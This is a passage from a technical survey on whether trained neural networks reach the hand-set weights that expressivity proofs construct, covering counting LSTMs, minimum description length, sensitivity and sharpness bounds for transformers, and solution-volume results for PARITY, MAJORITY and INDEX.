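| b | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | end 1 |

The value 0.76 is tanh(1). When more a's are still unmatched, the third entry is closer to 1, which only raises the probability the network gives to b as the next symbol. A softmax cannot output exactly zero, so impossible symbols get a probability of about 0.00006. The network made no mistakes on any string with n from 1 to 1,500. The counter stays exact up to about 16.8 million in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

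### The best of 3,360 training configurations

Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the number of training strings, the random starting weights, the penalty on the weights, the rate of dropout (which switches off random units during training) and whether training stopped early based on the validation error. Each run lasted up to 20,000 passes over the data.

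The network with the lowest validation error had trained on 950 strings with n up to 21. It was correct on every string up to n = 72 and failed from n = 73. One entry of its memory cell had become an inexact counter. On long strings the network predicted the end of the string one symbol too early, so it accepted strings with one b too few. On strings with n up to 1,500 it scored 77.3 per cent, against 100 per cent for the hand-set network.

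That score overstates how well the trained network performs, because it is the share of correct predictions at points where the next symbol is certain. On a long string, a network that predicts b after every b gets most of these points right, and only about 5 per cent of the test strings have n of 72 or less.

The training error does not distinguish the two networks. Lan and colleagues computed the objective at each network and on a grid of 2,601 points around it. The lowest cross-entropy per symbol was 0.358 around both. It was slightly lower, at 0.357, around the best network trained without early stopping or a penalty, but the lower error did not improve the counting, and accuracy there was only 65 per cent.

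Long strings hardly ever occur in the training data. The probability that the random process produces a string with n of 73 or more is 0.7⁷³, or about five in a trillion, so a network's output on such strings does not affect its training error. A finite sample also differs a little from the process that generated it. If 71 per cent of the a's in the sample are followed by another a, a network that predicts 0.71 has a lower training error than one that predicts the correct 0.70.

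However, a network that predicts 0.71 could still count perfectly. A lower training error than the hand-set network's therefore does not show that the objective disfavours counting, because the two networks may differ only in their probabilities. Cross-entropy on short strings seems to neither reward nor penalise exact counting.

### What penalties on large weights do

The two networks score differently once the objective includes a penalty on the weights. An L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty is λ times the sum of their squares. The table shows the lowest value of each objective that Lan and colleagues found near each network, with λ = 0.1. Lower is better.

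| Objective | Around the hand-set network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

With either penalty, the hand-set network scores far worse than the trained one. The absolute values of its weights add up to about 2,500, so at λ = 0.1 its L1 penalty is hundreds of times larger than its error. The two networks' errors agree to three decimal places, so the hand-set network could score better with an L1 penalty only if λ were below about 0.0000004.

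Some of the gap comes from the choice of 127. In 32-bit arithmetic, weights of 20 are already large enough for the gates to round to exactly 1, and the absolute values would then add up to roughly 475. The sum is about 160 for the trained network, so the penalty would still favour the trained network.

The penalties also change which weights near the hand-set network minimise the objective. With the L1 penalty, accuracy at the grid point with the lowest objective was 100 per cent for λ = 0.1, 96 per cent for λ = 0.5 and zero for λ = 1. With the L2 penalty, it was 99.9 per cent for all three values. The L2 penalty clearly favours smaller weights, but within this grid it reduces accuracy very little.

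### Minimum description length

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, the minimum description length (MDL), which is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. Only the network term is new. The data term is the usual cross-entropy, because a symbol with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.

To measure it, Lan and colleagues write every weight as a fraction. The code for a whole number has a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The code for 5, which is 101 in binary, is 1110101. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5.

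Under this code, a large weight can take fewer bits than a small one. The weight 127 takes fewer than 20 bits, but 0.02234, or 1117/50000, takes 57. An L1 or L2 penalty would instead penalise 127 more. The difference matters because a small number with many digits can hold a lot of information, as in the Turing-machine construction, where a single number stored a whole stack. Under MDL, memorising a chance pattern in the training sample is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the weights.

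MDL reverses the ranking. The hand-set network needs about 3,920 bits and the trained one about 5,880. Both fit the data almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from encoding the weights. The hand-set weights are mostly zeros and a few repeated whole numbers. The trained weights are arbitrary decimals, which Lan and colleagues rounded to fractions with denominators of at most 1,000 before counting bits. On the grid around the hand-set network, the network itself had the lowest description length.

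Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective, because the length of a fraction's description does not change smoothly with its value, which leaves no slope to follow. If a weight moves from 127 to 127.001, its description grows from fewer than 20 bits to 57, and an even smaller move can add more. Lan and colleagues therefore did not train an LSTM with MDL, and showed only that MDL ranks the networks correctly. In earlier work, Lan and others had used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones.

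Lan and colleagues also point out that their grid covers only a small part of the weight space, because it varies the weights along two random directions in a space of 108 dimensions. A network with small weights that counts perfectly might exist elsewhere, and an L1 or L2 penalty might favour it. Some flawed network might also have a shorter description than the hand-set one. They consider both possibilities unlikely but cannot rule them out.

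### Exact conditions for a single counting unit

For a simpler network, there is an exact description of all the weights that work. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a recurrent network with one ReLU unit that reads brackets. Its state h starts at 0 and changes like this:

opening bracket: h → max(0, U·h + a)

closing bracket: h → max(0, U·h + b)

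The network should end at 0 exactly when every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string. It provably does so on all strings if and only if a > 0, b = −a and U = 1.

The condition U = 1 leaves little room for error. Suppose a = 1, b = −1 and U = 0.99. After 100 opening brackets the state is 63 instead of 100, because each step loses 1 per cent of the count. The closing brackets then bring it to 0 after 49 steps, so the network accepts a string with 51 unmatched brackets. If U is above 1, the state grows too fast and does not return to 0 at the right time. With a smaller deviation from 1, the network still fails, but only on longer strings.

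El-Naggar and colleagues then computed the training objective for networks close to the correct one, varying U between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and a between 0.98 and 1.02. The network with the exact values counted correctly for longest, as the theorem requires. But other values gave the lowest error on validation strings of up to 50 symbols, for both error measures they tried.

They also trained networks that started with the correct weights, which were right on all test strings before training. After training with cross-entropy on balanced bracket strings of up to 50 symbols, with no trainable bias in the ReLU unit, the networks were still right on all new strings of those lengths, but on strings of 1,000 symbols they were right only 2.9 per cent of the time on average.

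This drift may come from the objective or from the optimiser. El-Naggar and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. With their learning rate of 0.01, its first steps change each weight by about 0.01, which is 20 times the largest change to U in their grid. Steps this large may have caused some of the loss of accuracy. The grid is clearer evidence that the objective does not favour the hand-set weights, because it involved no optimiser.

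The search also failed. Of 45 networks trained from random weights on balanced strings, only 18 reached an error much below their starting level, while all 20 networks without a trainable bias that started from the correct weights did. But none of the trained networks met the three conditions exactly.

Other work on counting fits this result. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) gives two exact conditions for counting in a linear network with a single unit and reports that trained networks generally do not meet them. For LSTMs, *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) notes that exact counting needs some gates to be fully open or closed. A brief inspection found such gates in only a few trained networks, and the error fell more and more slowly as training continued.

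### Starting from perfect networks on harder languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages. Besides a^n b^n, these include a language with two kinds of brackets, which requires a stack, and a small fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they started from a recurrent network that reproduces the correct probabilities.

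One experiment kept the architecture fixed and used a genetic algorithm to change the weights at random, keeping networks that scored better on the objective. On the English fragment, the error on test strings rose to 39 per cent above the optimum with an L2 penalty and 13 per cent above with an L1 penalty. With MDL it was 0.8 per cent above, and the network's description shrank from 870 bits to 552. On a^n b^n, the error was within 0.2 per cent of the optimum for all objectives.

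On two languages, MDL favoured a shorter but imperfect network over the perfect one, the kind of outcome Lan and colleagues had considered unlikely. When the algorithm could also change the architecture, it replaced the perfect network for the English fragment with one of 414 bits that gave zero probability to a symbol that does occur. On the language with two kinds of brackets, it replaced a network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose error was 2 per cent above the optimum.

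Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from the correct weights on the three languages where the network's functions have usable gradients. The error on the test strings rose slightly every time. For a^n b^n, it rose from 0.1 per cent above the optimum to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent above. The largest rise was for balanced brackets with an L1 penalty, from 0.8 to 5 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the networks could still count. The test set for a^n b^n goes more than 1,000 beyond the longest training string, but the error weights each string by its probability, so the longest strings contribute almost nothing. A network could fail on every string with n above 73 and still look nearly perfect on this measure.

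### Noisy automata and compiled graph algorithms

Counters tolerate little error in their weights because the correct weights satisfy exact equations. Networks that run finite automata tolerate some error, since each step pulls their states back to the right values. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* retrained its noisy hand-set networks on strings of up to 15 symbols.

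Training stopped once a network had made no errors on the validation strings for three consecutive passes over the data, and networks without noise usually met this condition immediately. The researchers kept only the 95 retrained networks that were right on all test strings, so the experiment describes recovered networks but doesn't measure how often networks recover.

The recovered networks still resembled the construction. The researchers grouped the hidden states into clusters, eight for each state of the automaton, and checked whether every cluster corresponded to a single automaton state. It did in 90 of the 95 retrained networks, but in only 58 per cent of 1,350 networks trained from random weights. The larger group also included several architectures and networks with accuracy as low as 80 per cent. Still, the result suggests that training which starts near a construction keeps some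 of its structure, at least if it stops as soon as the answers are right.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, made a similar comparison for graph algorithms using graph attention networks, in which each node holds a vector and repeatedly updates it by attending to its neighbours. Their method, neural compilation, sets the weights directly from a description of the algorithm. For Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths, each node's vector has four numbers: the shortest distance found so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path and the node's own index. Attention picks the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance.

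About 500 weights are enough for this. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks of this size from 1,024 random starts to see whether any would succeed by chance. For Bellman–Ford, the standard architecture averaged 39 per cent, and its best run reached 59 per cent. After they changed the architecture to make distances easier to store, the average was 74 per cent and the best run reached 89 per cent. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, the best run reached 99.6 per cent. The results don't show whether the search, the objective or both caused these shortfalls, because the researchers do not compare the training error of the compiled and trained networks.

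Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained the compiled networks further. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to an average of 81 per cent in one set of runs and 82 per cent in the other. The outcome depended strongly on the order of the training examples, with some runs staying at or near 100 per cent and others losing much of their accuracy (the standard deviation was about 15 points). If the objective alone had pushed the networks away from the compiled weights, the order should have mattered less, so noise in the individual training steps probably played a large part. They also cite a 2022 study by Honghua Zhang and colleagues, in which a transformer with weights set to carry out logical deduction moved away from the correct solution when trained further.

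### The same function with other weights

Training that moves a network away from the constructed weights has failed only if the network also stops computing the function. For the majority function (MAJORITY), a network can leave the constructed weights and still compute the function. The usual construction is a single attention layer with all query and key weights set to zero, so every position averages the whole string.

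Now suppose that a position gives a higher score, by an amount Δ, to positions with the same bit as its own. Let a 1 have the value +1 and a 0 the value −1, let x be the share of 1s in the string and write r for e^Δ. A position with a 1 then computes

A(x) = (rx − (1 − x)) / (rx + (1 − x))

and a position with a 0 computes −A(1 − x). The average over all positions is

x·A(x) − (1 − x)·A(1 − x)

For every Δ ≥ 0, this is positive if x is above one half and negative if x is below it. The network is therefore correct at every length for a range of weights, and the construction is the end point of that range, where Δ = 0.

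The training objective does not favour the hand-set weights. If 60 per cent of the bits are 1s, the output is 0.20 for Δ = 0 and 0.25 for Δ = 1.1. As long as the output layer stays the same, a larger output makes the correct answer more confident and so lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore tends to increase Δ, moving the network away from the proof's weights even though it makes no mistakes.

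Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how differently two networks behave, because reordering the hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A network with ten interchangeable units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. The networks that Mejri trained on Horn programs could reach substantial accuracy on unfamiliar inputs despite their distance from the constructed weights, though the paper gives no figures. A different order of the rules could account for part of that distance. But Mejri also found that individual units did not correspond to the conditions of individual rules, which suggests that the trained network spreads each rule over several units.

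An expressivity proof therefore does not explain how a trained network works, even if the network gives the same answers. That requires evidence from inside the network, so Saldyt and Kambhampati compared the attention patterns of trained and compiled networks. The trained networks for breadth-first search were nearly always right, but their attention resembled that of the compiled network only in the first few steps, and they predicted the algorithm's intermediate results well only early on. Across many runs, networks with higher accuracy were not clearly closer to the intended algorithm.

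The architecture can even make the intended algorithm awkward to carry out. In the standard graph attention network, edge lengths affect the attention weight a node gives each neighbour, but not the information it receives. A node therefore has no natural way to add up distances along a path. Trained networks still averaged 87 per cent on Bellman–Ford, and Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that the networks pass the distances through the attention scores or compute them in the output layers.

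A trained network sometimes behaves less like the correct program than like a different one. Saldyt and Kambhampati describe an example from work on ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. One ALTA program for PARITY processes the bits one by one and is correct at every length. Another counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd, but it does not work at every length. Trained transformers behaved like the program that counts the 1s.

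Recurrent networks trained on regular languages match the theory better in the automaton they run than in their weights. The study of hidden states found that most of these networks used more clusters than the smallest automaton has states. Where every cluster belonged to a single state, the clusters gave an automaton, and merging its equivalent states produced the correct one. Minsky's construction also has more clusters than states, one for each combination of state and last symbol, but its weights are not the ones that training found.

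## How much of the weight space computes the function

Training can end at any weight setting that computes the function, so the size and flatness of the region of such settings matter. The region is flat if small changes to the weights barely change the network's outputs. Solution volume measures its size as the share of a bounded part of weight space in which the network computes the function. Much of the research on size and flatness starts from the function's average sensitivity.

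### Average sensitivity

Average sensitivity, which also gave the limit on one-layer transformers, is a mean over strings. For a yes-or-no function f and a string x of n bits, the sensitivity s(x) is the number of positions where flipping that one bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is then

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(x)

FIRST has sensitivity 1 and PARITY has sensitivity n on every string. MAJORITY has nonzero sensitivity only on strings close to a tie. For three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. For 101 bits, about 16 per cent of the strings have 50 or 51 ones. Each of these has 51 sensitive positions, so the average is about 8. In general the average is close to √(2n/π).

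| Function, n = 101 | Average sensitivity | Strings on which no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | none |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | about 84 per cent |
| PARITY | 101 | none |

If the answers are coded as 1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The average sensitivity is also the average size of these subsets, with each subset weighted by its squared coefficient. For PARITY, the only nonzero coefficient is on the full set of n bits, and for FIRST it is on a single bit.

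### Why a sensitive transformer is brittle

Hahn's lemma limits how much one input bit can move a transformer's output, and layer normalisation offers a way around the limit. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, worked out what this way around costs. They define a quantity called blowup. For a given string, take the largest factor 1/√(variance + ε) by which each layer's normalisation multiplies a vector, add 1, and multiply the results over all layers. A second quantity, C, summarises the size of the weights and of the position vectors. It grows exponentially with the query and key weights of all layers after the first. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer that computes f, they proved

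C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ asₙ(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

where E is the average over all strings of length n. A sensitive function therefore needs large weights, large normalisation factors or both. For PARITY the right-hand side grows like √(n / log n), which is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For MAJORITY it shrinks slowly, and for FIRST it is practically zero, so neither function requires more blowup on average as strings get longer.

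The term √(n log n) comes from how attention spreads information. On nearly all strings, the total influence of all n bits on a vector in the first layer is at most of order log n, because no single bit gets much of the attention in a string with many 0s and many 1s. An exception is a string of 0s, where flipping any bit strongly changes the output of a head that attends to 1s, but such strings are rare.

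Their second theorem concerns what happens when the weights change slightly. It uses a measure called sharpness. Add a random vector Δ of length ρ to the weights θ, and average the squared change in the output over all strings and all directions:

sharpness = E[(T_θ+Δ(x) − T_θ(x))²]

If the network outputs 1 or −1, then for any small ρ and long enough strings, the sharpness is at least about asₙ/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the length d of the network's vectors. For PARITY this lower bound is close to 1, the squared error of a network that always outputs 0.

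1. A normalisation factor can be huge only if the entries of the incoming vector are almost equal, so that their variance is close to zero.
2. A random change of the weights shifts this vector in a random direction. The shifted vector almost never has nearly equal entries, because d − 1 independent differences would have to vanish together.
3. The changed network therefore has only modest blowup. By the first theorem, its average sensitivity grows at most like n^(½ + 6L/d), up to a logarithmic factor, where L is the number of layers. If d is greater than 12L, this is a vanishing share of n.
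4. A function with such low sensitivity puts almost all its weight on parities over small subsets. PARITY puts all of its weight on the full set, so the two functions are almost uncorrelated.

In Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network, the last normalisation receives the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). For n = 1,000, s is about 0.0000015 or −0.0000015, depending on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. If a change in the weights adds random numbers of about 0.001 to this vector, the normalisation amplifies them instead of s, and the network gives practically the same output for odd and even counts.

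A small enough change to the weights leaves the network correct on strings of a given length, but any fixed change, however small, causes errors on long enough strings. A network that computes PARITY at every length would therefore need weights that match its solution exactly.

C includes the largest position vector, so the theorem does not cover the four-layer PARITY network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which needs no normalisation and whose position vectors grow without bound. Hahn and Rofin treat only transformers without a causal mask, and they note that their results describe the landscape of the objective, not the path that training takes through it.

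### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers, each on strings of a single length between 4 and 30, with ten random starts per function and length. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured the sharpness. For PARITY, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each additional bit and was near the theoretical value of 1 at about 30 bits. The increase per bit was 0.0018 for MAJORITY, 28 times smaller than for PARITY, and 0.00006 for FIRST.

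These figures include only successful runs, because Hahn and Rofin discarded every network with a mean squared error above 0.001. So training sometimes found the sharp solutions for PARITY. In 39 successful runs on strings of 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. It later declined, but after 100,000 steps it was still well above the values for less sensitive functions.

The same preference for flat solutions affects what a transformer infers from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions on ten bits and trained a transformer on the values for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. The function that the trained network computed on all the strings was less sensitive than the original, and its sensitivity was lower when the network had seen fewer examples. New transformers trained on this inferred function ended in flatter minima than transformers trained on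 the original. A random function has no pattern to learn, so this tendency must come from the architecture and its training.

A transformer can avoid this problem by writing the running parity after each bit. Each step then depends only on the previous parity and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays constant as the string gets longer. A small transformer trained this way kept low sharpness on strings of around 300 bits.

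### Settings that fill no volume

A set of parameter settings has measure zero if it takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked for which functions the suitable weights have measure zero. They looked at how many strings have each sensitivity (0, 1, 2 and so on) rather than at the average sensitivity. A string with sensitivity 0 can be called insensitive, since no single flip changes the function's output.

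They count an answer only if the output is above a fixed margin ξ or below −ξ. Suppose all weights are random numbers from a bounded range, in a transformer with L layers and vectors of length D. With probability 1, the resulting network has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

insensitive strings at every sufficiently large length N. This holds even if the ε in the layer normalisation is zero. PARITY and FIRST have no insensitive strings at all, so the weights that compute either of them at every length have measure zero.

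The proof extends Hahn and Rofin's argument from one weight setting and its neighbours to the whole region. For any given string, random weights almost never produce the nearly constant vectors that cause large blowup, so flipping a bit of a long string almost always moves the output by less than the margin. The probability of an exception falls so fast as the length N grows that the probabilities for all lengths have a finite sum, which means only finitely many lengths can be exceptions.

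This bias does not simply reflect how many functions there are of each kind. A random transformer has a great many insensitive strings, but a function chosen by tossing a coin for every string has exactly one on average, because each string is insensitive with probability 2⁻ᴺ. About 37 per cent of such functions have none.

The "sufficiently large" input length in the theorem can be in the hundreds. For a transformer with six layers and vectors of length 512, the formula gives N^37.6 insensitive strings. At N = 100 this is about 10⁷⁵, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The formula exceeds the total number of strings up to a length of about 310, so the theorem cannot describe this network on shorter inputs. Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of 100 bits. All of those trained on FIRST and MAJORITY learned the task perfectly, but those trained on PARITY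 did not reach the right sensitivities.

Transformers therefore learn FIRST, although it is unlearnable according to the theorem. For MAJORITY, which has exponentially many insensitive strings, Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the suitable weights fill a positive volume. But a lemma in their proof contradicts this, at least for networks whose vectors are long compared with the number of layers. The lemma implies that if we fix one string of each length, the probability that a random transformer is insensitive on that string approaches 1 as the length grows. MAJORITY is sensitive on nearly balanced strings, such as one with 50 zeros and 51 ones, so the weights that compute it at all lengths also have measure zero. The same holds for any function that has at least one sensitive string at every length.

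For ε above zero, as in real implementations, Kövér and colleagues proved the stronger result that, with bounded weights and a fixed margin, no parameter setting computes such a function at every length.

Having a measure-zero set of weights that compute the function at all lengths therefore does not distinguish PARITY from the functions that transformers learn. At any single length there are only finitely many strings, so a network that answers them all correctly with some margin still answers them correctly after a small enough change to its weights, provided that no normalisation divides by zero. The set of solutions then has positive volume, and the informative question is how fast that volume shrinks as strings get longer.

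### How fast the volume shrinks

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated this rate for a one-layer transformer with one attention head. Each weight is a random number between −B and B, and the solution volume at length n is the probability that the network answers every string of that length correctly. The networks multiply all attention scores by log n, as Chiang and Cholak had proposed for FIRST, and have no layer normalisation. An answer needs no minimum margin to count as correct.

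For FIRST, the volume stays above a fixed positive number for all n. The attention score can fall off quadratically with distance from position 1, and a neighbourhood of weights produces this pattern at every length.

For MAJORITY, the volume shrinks like 1/(n log n). The network has no position information, so its output depends only on the share of attention that falls on the 1s. If 0s and 1s get the same score, adding one more 1 to the count raises this share by 1/n, and the network's threshold has to fall in the gap between the shares for the two middle counts. This gives the factor 1/n. The factor 1/log n arises because the gap narrows if 1s and 0s get different scores. For n = 101, a score difference of 1 before scaling reduces the gap from 0.0099 to about 0.0004.

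Because the gap shrinks as strings get longer, training on short strings can fail to reveal an error in the threshold. Suppose a network puts the threshold at 50.9 per cent ones instead of 50. It is right on every string of up to 55 bits, because even the narrowest majority, 28 to 27, is 50.909 per cent ones. At 511 bits, it wrongly rejects strings with 256 to 260 ones, which make up about 17 per cent of random strings.

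INDEX is harder still. The network receives a string followed by a number k and has to return the kth bit. Zhu and Chiang describe each position j by the numbers j and j², which lets the attention score be a downward parabola with its peak at j = k. The difference in score between position k + Δ and position k is

Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the weights. The peak is in the right place for every k if χ, ℓ and φ are zero and δ is negative. The error in χ is multiplied by k² and the error in ℓ by k. If δ is −1, everything else is exact and χ is 0.001 instead of zero, the peak for k = 10 is off by a tenth of a position, and attention still favours the right bit. For k = 100, the peak is 11 positions too far to the right. For strings of length n, χ must therefore lie within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n, which makes the volume shrink like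 1/n³.

Zhu and Chiang trained 20 networks per task on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them on strings of 511.

| Task and model | Solution volume | Factor by which it shrinks from n = 10 to n = 100 | Accuracy at 511 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | constant | 1 | 100% |
| MAJORITY, no positions | 1/(n log n) | 20 | 82.6% |
| MAJORITY, sine and cosine positions | 1/(n³ log n) | 2,000 | 87.5% |
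| INDEX | 1/n³ | 1,000 | 59.6% |
| INDEX, modified model | 1/n | 10 | 85.1% |

The shrinkage factors follow from the rates alone. For MAJORITY, n log n grows about 20-fold, from 23 to 461, while n³ grows 1,000-fold. The accuracies of the three basic models are in the same order. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only three tasks and they differ in many other ways.

The INDEX experiments give better evidence because they test the mechanism. Among 100 networks trained on INDEX with five different maximum lengths, those with smaller errors in χ and ℓ were more accurate on longer strings. The rank correlation between error and accuracy was −0.66 for χ and −0.52 for ℓ. Zhu and Chiang then changed the model so that the part of the query that multiplies j² cannot grow with k. This removes the error that grows like k², without adding weights, and the volume then shrinks only like 1/n.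 Accuracy at 511 bits rose from 59.6 to 85.1 per cent. For networks trained on at most 11 bits, accuracy at 111 bits rose only from 57 to 63 per cent.

MAJORITY with positions given by the sine and cosine of j does not fit the ranking. The volume of weights that compute it shrinks even faster than for INDEX, because the influence of the positions has to cancel almost exactly. Yet networks trained with these positions did about as well as networks without positions. Averaged over all test lengths, they did better for two of the five training lengths and worse for three.

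The likely reason is that the volume counts only networks that are right on every string, while the tests use random strings. If a network gives some positions slightly more attention than others, its error on a random string grows like √n, but so does the typical lead of one symbol over the other. The share of random strings the network gets wrong therefore changes little with length, apart from the slow effect of the log n scaling. A misplaced threshold is worse, since it shifts the required count in proportion to n. Either error excludes a network from the solution volume, but only the misplaced threshold does much harm to average accuracy on long strings.

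PARITY has a volume of exactly zero in all of these models once n is larger than h + 1, where h is the number of ReLU units. The correct answer switches with every additional 1 in the input, and h units allow too few switches. One-layer transformers of fixed width therefore cannot compute PARITY for large n, in line with the theorem of Kozachinskiy and colleagues. This result does not explain why training misses the solutions that exist in transformers with two or more layers. Zhu and Chiang leave the volume for deeper networks to future work.

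### FIRST with and without scaled attention

For FIRST, one calculation gives a constant volume and the other gives measure zero, but they concern different architectures. With bounded weights and no scaling, the first position's share of the attention must shrink as strings get longer, as it does in Chiang and Cholak's simple network for FIRST. Multiplying all attention scores by log n prevents this shrinkage.

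Kövér and colleagues analysed transformers without the scaling, and their bound on the influence of one bit would not hold with the scaling. They also require a fixed margin, while Zhu and Chiang accept any correct answer. Chiang and Cholak's experiments, in which transformers stayed accurate on long strings only with scaling, are consistent with both results. Scaling in the first layer does not help with PARITY, because Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness still applies.

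### From a small region to a failed training run

Kövér and colleagues conclude that functions without insensitive strings are "provably unlearnable". In the lay summary of *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, they compare the solutions for PARITY to a hidden valley and write that training "cannot easily navigate there either". However, their theorem covers random weights, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss.

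Training can find a good approximation to a function even if the weights that compute it exactly have measure zero. For example, a network y = wx with a single weight w computes y = 2x only at w = 2, but gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to that value.

Kövér and colleagues support the step by comparing training to Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over weights and rules out those that do not fit the data. Anything that had probability zero at the start still does at the end. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

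There is a more direct argument for plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic. One training step is a smooth map almost everywhere, and for almost every step size it does not map any region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. If the starting weights are random, they avoid any given set of measure zero with probability 1, and so do the weights after any finite number of steps. In the example, w never equals 2 exactly, with probability 1.

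The theorem does extend to trained networks, but it shows only that a trained transformer will almost surely fail at some length, and it does not give that length. This is as true of FIRST and MAJORITY as of PARITY. The important difference is how large an error a near miss causes. With w = 2.001, all predictions are off by 0.05 per cent, whereas a transformer that narrowly misses a solution for PARITY gives nearly useless answers on long strings. The PARITY result follows from Hahn and Rofin's sharpness theorem, not from the volume.

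Training can also succeed at the lengths it uses even when the suitable weights occupy a small volume. Zhu and Chiang's networks learned INDEX on strings of up to 51 bits, and some of Hahn and Rofin's learned PARITY on strings of up to 30. The PARITY runs had plenty of data, since each drew about ten million strings, roughly ten times the number of distinct 20-bit strings.

Sharpness may be one reason many other runs fail. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η overshoots in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so each step increases the error. If the minimum gets sharper as n grows, the steps must get smaller. This would make it hard to stay at a solution, but it doesn't explain why training often makes no progress towards one. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that their small transformers could not even fit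 the training data for PARITY, which they interpret as a barrier to optimisation.

Another problem with reading volume as a probability is that the probability depends on the assumed distribution of weights, and no one starts training from a uniform distribution over a box. Zhu and Chiang started the vectors that multiply j and j² from very small values, with standard deviations of about 0.002 for j and 0.00004 for j² at a maximum length of 51. They acknowledge that starting weights and optimisation can concentrate on particular parts of the space, so differences in volume need not lead to differences in accuracy.

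Sharpness also depends on how the network is parameterized. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function stays the same, but the same amount of noise in the weights has a different effect.

Rescaling a network's weights to lower either its sharpness or the size of the weights often raises the other, so Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) consider the two together in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. For functions that are sums of a few parities over small subsets, they construct a transformer with hand-set weights and calculate its sharpness and the size of its weights. They then bound the error on new strings for any network that fits the training data, is no sharper than the construction, and has weights that are no larger. The bound holds even if training finds different weights from the constructed ones, as long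 as the network meets these conditions.

In one example from Lintilhac and Shaikh, the target is a sum of ten parities, each over two bits, on strings of 20 bits. If they estimate one term by measurement, the guarantee becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, less than 1 per cent of all strings. If they bound that term mathematically instead, it requires about two billion examples. In their experiments, trained networks were roughly a hundred times flatter and smaller than the construction, so the condition seems realistic for such functions. For PARITY over all bits, their bound grows exponentially with the length of the string, but only linearly if the network writes out intermediate steps.

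The proof assumes that the learner finds a flat solution with no training error. It does not show that gradient descent finds one, but experiments can test whether it does.

### Why the same function is not brittle in a recurrent network

Recurrent networks learn PARITY even though the function is just as sensitive when they compute it, so high sensitivity cannot fully explain why transformers struggle to learn it. The cause must lie in how a transformer produces that sensitivity. A transformer of fixed depth has to detect a difference of one part in n in a few steps, whereas a recurrent network takes one simple step per symbol.

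In the hand-set PARITY network with H = 7.18, each symbol shrinks a small deviation from the steady state to less than a third of its size. If slightly wrong weights push the units off by e at every step, the deviations add up to at most e(1 + ⅓ + ⅑ + …) = 1.5e, however long the string is. All weights in some neighbourhood of the hand-set ones therefore compute PARITY at every length. The set of such weights has a positive volume, which bounded transformers with a fixed margin cannot achieve.

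Some tasks are brittle for recurrent networks too. A single ReLU unit counts brackets correctly at all lengths only if its weights satisfy U = 1 and b = −a exactly, and such settings have measure zero. MAJORITY also requires an unbounded count, so a recurrent network whose states always return to a few fixed values cannot compute it. A transformer gets the share of 1s from a single average.

Whether a function is brittle depends on the architecture as well as the function. Hahn and Rofin suspect that their theorem reflects a general limit on parallel computation of bounded depth, which networks can avoid by taking more steps for longer inputs. Training may still fail to reach a large region of solutions, because the contraction that protects the recurrent network from errors in its weights also weakens the error signal.

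## What tests on longer inputs show

A parameter setting that computes PARITY at every length must be correct on strings of 500 symbols, even if training used only strings of up to 40. Testing a trained network on longer strings is therefore the natural way to check whether training has found such a setting, since a network can be correct on new strings of the training lengths and still fail on longer ones.

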